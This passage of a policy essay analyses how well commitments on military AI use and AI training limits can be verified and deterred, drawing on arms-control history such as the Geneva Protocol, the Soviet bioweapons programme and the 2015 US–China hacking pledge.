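A government can follow the exact wording of a substitute commitment and still do what the original ruled out. It could keep AI away from the launch equipment but have a model write the assessment that the leader reads just before deciding. It could build drones with a wingspan of 14 meters. It could have one officer sign 1,000 orders a day, or hide the report of a serious incident among hundreds of reports about faulty sensors.

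States have used such gaps before. The INF Treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, so the United States and the Soviet Union could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Better algorithms weaken training limits in a similar way. Daley points out that extra computation during inference can also add abilities to a model without a new training run.

The danger is greatest when a government mistakes a check on the substitute for a check on the purpose. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a rival breaks the purpose in one year out of twenty, but that four times out of five it does so in a way that the substitute permits. A perfect check on the substitute, with no false alarms, then reports nothing wrong in most of the years with a breach. After a clean report, the chance of a breach is

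0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

The inspection has lowered the risk only from 5% to 4%. A government that took the clean report as proof would think the risk was zero, and might cut the intelligence work that could reveal a breach.

Negotiators can reduce this danger by writing the purpose into the agreement beside the substitute, and by creating a commission where each side can question conduct that seems to defeat the purpose. The INF Treaty had a commission for questions about compliance. Negotiators could also make the numerical limits expire. A limit of 15 meters might lapse after three years unless both sides renewed it, which would force them to consider what smaller drones had become able to do since.

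Frequent reviews risk what Daley describes as a feedback loop. Opponents of an agreement can point to any remaining doubt and demand more inspections. Because more inspections would expose more secrets, the other side restricts access, which creates more doubt. Daley recommends designing each check so that the inspected state can verify what information the inspectors collected and kept. New demands for access should also be based on tests of how well the existing checks work, which would make it harder to stall an agreement with speculation.

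Combining several substitute claims closes some of the gaps. The rule on aircraft does not cover a drone with a 14-meter wingspan, but each strike the drone carries out on another country still needs an officer's order and a sealed record. None of the four claims covers the assessment on the leader's screen. To cover it with a fifth, negotiators would have to decide how much a model may contribute to a leader's briefing, and inspectors would need access to the command network to check.

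## Whether a commitment that is hard to check is a weak one

People may call a promise weak because a rival is unlikely to detect a breach, because a state could break it quickly and easily, or because states may in fact break it. Many commitments on AI use are weak in the first sense, since outsiders and even inspectors would miss much of the cheating. They aren't necessarily weak in the other two senses. Governments have kept promises that nobody could check and openly broken others.

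### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a state would like to break a promise and only fear of the consequences holds it back. It has reason to keep the promise if

p × C > G

where *p* is the chance that its rival detects the breach, *C* is what detection would cost the state, and *G* is what the state gains from the breach. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the points in this example are invented:

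| | Secret training run | Software that approves targets without review |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach (G) | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of detection (C) | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of detection needed | more than 50% | more than 20% |
| Actual chance of detection | 80% | 5% |
| Expected cost (p × C) | 16 | 0.5 |
| Does fear of detection deter the state? | Yes | No |

The use commitment needs a lower chance of detection than the training limit, because a breach gains the violator less, but the actual chance is still far too low. A harsher penalty could make up for this. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation helped it, whether or not that seems fair to the victim. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty for a breach worth 2 points would have to exceed 40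 points. A state may doubt that its rival would impose so severe a penalty over an officer approving targets without reading about them.

It also matters when the rival finds out. If the rival discovers a training run early and forces a stop, the violator suffers the penalty and loses the gain. The condition becomes p × C > (1 − p) × G, and the chance of detection needed in the example falls from 50% to 33%. But a state that has let software approve targets for a month keeps whatever it gained in that month, even if it is then caught.

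But a long breach gives the rival more chances to detect it. If the 5% applies to each month, and the state has to break the rule for two years to gain its 2 points, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%. That raises the expected loss to about 7 points, which should deter the state. A promise that held through years of peace could still fail at the start of a war. The whole gain might come in the first week, which would leave the rival little time to detect the breach, and governments that are already fighting have little trade or goodwill left to lose if they are caught.

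Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out a fuller condition for a state that is tempted to arm in secret. Leaving out their discount on future gains, a deal without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × A − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, *A* is the advantage of success, and *k* is the cost of trying. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheater loses its reward.

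For a slow project, with λ = 0.05, perfect detection raises that chance from 5% to 100%. For a breach that nearly always succeeds at once, with λ = 0.95, it raises the chance only from 95% to 100%. Monitoring adds almost nothing in the second case because so few attempts fail. The cheater still loses its reward, but only because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns immediately when an effort has succeeded. They designed the model for slow arms programs, so applying it with λ near 1 is a stretch. For AI, their assumption is reasonable if the prohibited use has effects that others notice, such as missile strikes, but it fails if an AI model quietly searches a rival's software for flaws.

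### The case for weakness by nature

The most basic problem is how quickly a state could gain from breaking a commitment. Breakout time is the time it needs to go from keeping the commitment to gaining from the breach. In nuclear inspections, this is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and inspectors can plan their visits around it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, explain why breakout time is harder to estimate for AI. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace on a chip, and there is no mature science for predicting how fast AI will improve.

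Suppose that an inspector visits once every 30 days and recognizes any breach in progress, and that the cheater does not know the date of the next visit. The chance that a visit falls within the breach is then:

| Breach | Duration | Chance that a visit falls within it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 290,000 H100s | 100 days | 100% |
| The same run on Colossus 2 | 26 days | 87% |
| Software approves all targets during a surprise attack | 1 day | 3% |

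More frequent visits would not solve this. Even if an inspector watched the console every day and never made a mistake, a technician could change a setting minutes after the war began and the inspector left. Daley writes that a regime for limiting training "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has copied the model. Even immediate detection of a changed setting may give no useful warning.

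Commitments on use also tend to permit an activity in some circumstances and forbid it in others, and such rules have a poor record in war. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states have generally complied better with complete bans. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited bombing "undefended" cities, which required states to agree on what counted as defended. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to bomb only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A rule that AI may suggest a target but not choose it leaves at least as much room for mistakes, and a rival may not be able to tell whether an attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction.

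The one encouraging exception is a 1995 protocol that bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban therefore depends on what the designer intended and sets no limit on the laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas many expect AI to decide wars.

Doubt alone can also destroy a commitment. Suppose that two armies both want to keep humans in control as long as the other does:

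- If both keep the promise, each gets 4 points.
- If both break it, each gets 2.
- If only one breaks it, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0, because the cheater's weapons react faster.

Neither army wants to cheat against an honest rival. But if an army thinks its rival is honest with probability *q*, it expects 4q points from keeping the promise and 3q + 2(1 − q) from breaking it. Keeping the promise is better only if *q* is above two thirds. An army that is 60% sure its rival is honest will therefore cheat first, even though both sides would have preferred restraint. Monitoring can make this worse. Lamberth and Scharre warn that if a device reported every change to a weapon's software, a harmless update just before a conflict could look like a violation.

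Inspections might remove the doubt, but they are also harder for states to accept for use than for training. Coe and Vaynman argue that no deal is possible if detecting cheating requires more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow. They illustrate this with nuclear weapons. Producing fissile material takes a few large, slow plants that are hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, needs little space, and could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter far more places that hold other secrets. Training a model resembles producing the material, and using the model resembles building the weapon.

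### The case against

A short breakout time does not by itself make a commitment weak, because other states can still see some fast breaches. A missile strike takes minutes, but the country it hits knows about it at once. States can also make rules for conduct that others will see. Lamberth and Scharre propose agreeing on how armed autonomous ships should behave near other ships, including how they signal that they are about to use force. The other crew could see what the ship did, so it would not matter which algorithm steered it. They accept that this would not work for AI in nuclear command, which a rival cannot observe.

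In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can also be worth making even if one state could break it and arm faster than its rival could respond. The rival would face that danger without a deal too. If monitoring were perfect and revealed no other secrets, the deal would leave the rival no worse off, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race while it lasted. But this assumes that the rival stays as well prepared as it would have been without a deal, and a government that trusts a promise may stop preparing.

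The gain from a breach may also be small or even negative. The deterrence condition is about states that want to cheat. If letting software decide makes an army more likely to shoot down its own aircraft or start a war by accident, *G* is below zero and the army has reason to keep humans in control even if nobody checks. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) identified preventing accidents as something Washington and Beijing could agree on without unrealistic limits on military technology. A small gain also reduces the need for monitoring. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much less. A handful of officers approving targets too quickly probably changes the balance very little.

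Downs and colleagues would ask whether such a promise achieves anything. They argue that states may comply with most treaties because they mainly sign treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% and still makes few mistakes at concerts. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states depart far from what they would otherwise have done, and they expect deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement. In their example of two countries that cut tariffs, a 5% cut holds if each side can punish cheating for two periods, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

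By this measure, the Lima statement may be shallow. If neither Biden nor Xi wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons, their successors' compliance would be little evidence of the promise's power. But supporters have a good reply in the example of the two armies, where both sides wanted restraint and only doubt prevented it. A statement that raised each army's confidence in the other from 60% to 70% would change what both did, without any punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that such coordination problems need little enforcement, but they doubt that the same method would work for promises that a state has an interest in breaking.

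For those promises, states can still respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war. Treaties helped enemies agree on what restraint meant, but a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This required no inspectors, but each side had to notice what the other was doing, so reciprocity can protect rules about strikes much better than rules about what happens inside a command center.

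A breach need not end an agreement. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union violated the SALT II agreement by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting test data, and violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. Neither agreement collapsed because of this, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while those disputes were still open.

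### Poison gas: the Geneva Protocol of 1925

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but allowed states to make and store them. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer consider themselves bound if another country failed to comply. In practice, they had promised not to use gas first.

The Protocol had no inspectors, but a gas attack leaves victims with recognizable injuries and contaminates the ground. Stockpiles were much easier to hide. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the United States wanted nearby in case Germany used gas first. The doctors treating the survivors did not know at first what had burned them.

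The major powers did not use gas against one another on the battlefields of Europe in that war, although they had plenty of it. The exceptions elsewhere show that fear of retaliation held them back. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could respond in kind. In the 1980s, Iraq used gas against Iran, and UN investigators confirmed it in 1984. Iraq continued for another four years because other governments did little to punish it. In the deterrence condition, *p* was close to 1 but *C* was close to 0, so better detection would not have helped.

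The Protocol is good evidence that a promise about use can hold between enemies without inspections. That evidence transfers poorly to AI because gas stockpiles were hidden but their use was visible, while satellites can see AI data centers but not most of the uses. The comparison works for AI that chooses targets only to the extent that victims can tell who or what chose them. Gas was also less useful than its inventors had hoped. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and few armies would describe AI that way.

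### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans making, storing and acquiring biological weapons, so it is not strictly a use commitment. But it closely resembles the hard cases in AI because what it allows depends on purpose. A state may keep dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful work, in quantities that such work justifies, and no routine inspections check what it does with them.

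The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. No senior scientist from the program defected until 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

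Fourteen years passed between 1975 and that defection. With a 5% chance of such a discovery each year, the program would have had a 49% chance of staying secret that long, so the record is consistent with a very low rate of detection despite the enormous staff. A secret use of AI could involve only half a dozen people. The program's record is the best historical evidence that promises about purpose are weak in all three senses, and it is hard to dismiss.

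Supporters of use commitments can still point out that although the Soviet Union broke its promise not to make biological weapons, nobody has shown that it used them in a war after 1975. The rule against use seems to have held even though the rule against possession did not, but the Soviet Union fought no war in which it badly needed such weapons. United States compliance is weak evidence that the Convention worked, because President Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. In Downs and colleagues' sense, the treaty was shallow for the United States and deep for the Soviet Union, which broke it.

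### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. India has a similar policy with some exceptions. No state, with or without such a pledge, has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so the record can't show whether the pledges made any difference.

Everyone would notice a breach, so *p* is close to 1, whereas secret AI-assisted hacking may go unnoticed for years. But the breakout time can be as short as the time it takes to order a launch. A government that receives such a pledge has to judge from its rival's plans and equipment what that rival would do in a crisis. After German reunification, East German military records showed that the Warsaw Pact had continued to plan for early nuclear strikes. China, by contrast, was thought for decades to store most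 of its warheads apart from its missiles. Moving them together would have taken time and might have been visible, so the pledge had some physical support.

Physical separation between AI and weapons could support an AI commitment in the same way. If software can take over the decision to fire only after someone installs a cable in each of 500 launchers, the breakout time rises from minutes to days or weeks, and more people know about the preparations. The near-zero breakout time of a software setting is therefore partly a design choice, though physical separation would slow legitimate changes just as much.

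### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through hacking for commercial advantage. The pledge still allowed ordinary spying, so whether a Chinese hack of an American company broke it depended on what Beijing did with the files. Of the four cases, this is the most similar to a commitment on AI use and the only one with monthly data.

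The data came from a private security company. For FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), analysts reviewed the activity of 72 groups that they suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, FireEye counted 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016. The numbers for three of the months were:

- April 2014: more than 70
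- July 2015, two months before the pledge: 40
- May 2016, eight months after it: fewer than 5

(FireEye counted the intrusions that were active in each month, so a long one presumably appears several times.)

Nearly half of this fall came before the pledge. From April 2014 to July 2015, the count dropped by about two a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 20 in May 2016. The actual figure was less than a quarter of that, so something probably sped up the decline, though not necessarily the pledge. FireEye dated the change to mid-2014 and suspected three causes: Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American countermeasures. *C* was already rising before Xi made the pledge. The US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before the summit, news reports said that Washington was preparing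 sanctions.

The decline may also be smaller than it looks. A year after the agreement, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cautioned that Chinese hackers might have become stealthier. FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that hackers had installed "back doors" for later spying in at least two of the American companies hacked in 2016, but that FireEye had no evidence that they had stolen data. Nine months after the pledge, a senior US official was not ready to say that China was fully complying. Nobody disputed that the intrusions had happened, but the pledge concerned their purpose.

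In spring 2018, the US Trade Representative said China had violated the agreement, in a report that helped prepare the way for tariffs. In July, the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behavior had worsened over the past year (C4ISRNET 2018). But he also said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015 (South China Morning Post, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*).

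A later article from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Beijing had always meant to continue and only wanted to stop getting caught. The deterrence condition suggests another explanation. C4ISRNET cited experts who thought the trade war had given Beijing a financial reason to resume hacking, which raised *G*. Once Washington imposed tariffs anyway, it had less left to threaten, which lowered *C*. Both explanations fit the public evidence. The pledge seems to have coincided with two or three years of less hacking, or at least less visible hacking, which still has some value.

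The evidence existed because the hackers had to enter other people's computers. Lawfare emphasized the role of private security companies, which could show both governments whether the pledge was working. Similar evidence from a power grid's own computers could help verify a rival's commitment not to attack the grid with AI, but not a commitment not to search for its flaws.

### Whether training limits are stronger

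A limit that outsiders can check is not always one that states keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size of warships, which are about as visible as weapons get. Coe and Vaynman consider the limits on large warships the most successful attempt at arms control between the world wars, because spies could reliably verify them. Downs and colleagues look at the same treaty and see many violations. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to about 36,000 tons each, 9% above the limit of 33,000 for converted ships. A Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, exceeded its announced size by 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about. (Downs and colleagues also list the giant battleship *Yamato*, but Japan started building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.)

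Both judgments can be right. The treaty did slow the building of battleships, and a ship that is 9% too heavy does not decide a war. It is less clear that an AI agreement could tolerate errors of that size. A training run 9% above the limit would probably matter little, but a single hidden site could produce a model far above it.

States have little choice but to regulate how some technologies are used. Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Americans feared inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. By the two tests Daley takes from Vaynman and Volpe, satellites had become hard to distinguish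 from weapons and deeply integrated into civilian life. Ordinary AI models are at least as difficult on both counts. If states can't limit the models themselves, they may only be able to agree on rules for how people use them, even though they would then usually respond after the damage is done.

For now, AI training is an exception because a large run needs many chips. But the advantage shrinks as abilities spread. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, a 16-fold drop every three years. They also note that open-source equivalents of two early OpenAI models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months.

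How much this matters depends on how much of the danger comes from models that already exist. Suppose that a training limit holds 95% of the time but affects only dangers from future models, while a use commitment covers every danger but holds only 30% of the time:

| Share of the danger from existing models | Prevented by the training limit | Prevented by the use commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 30% |
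| 68% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 19% | 30% |

With these invented numbers, the commitment that is harder to check prevents more harm once existing models account for more than about two thirds of the danger. If use commitments held only 10% of the time, that threshold would be about 90%. Existing models' share of the danger grows whenever a developer publishes the weights of a stronger one.
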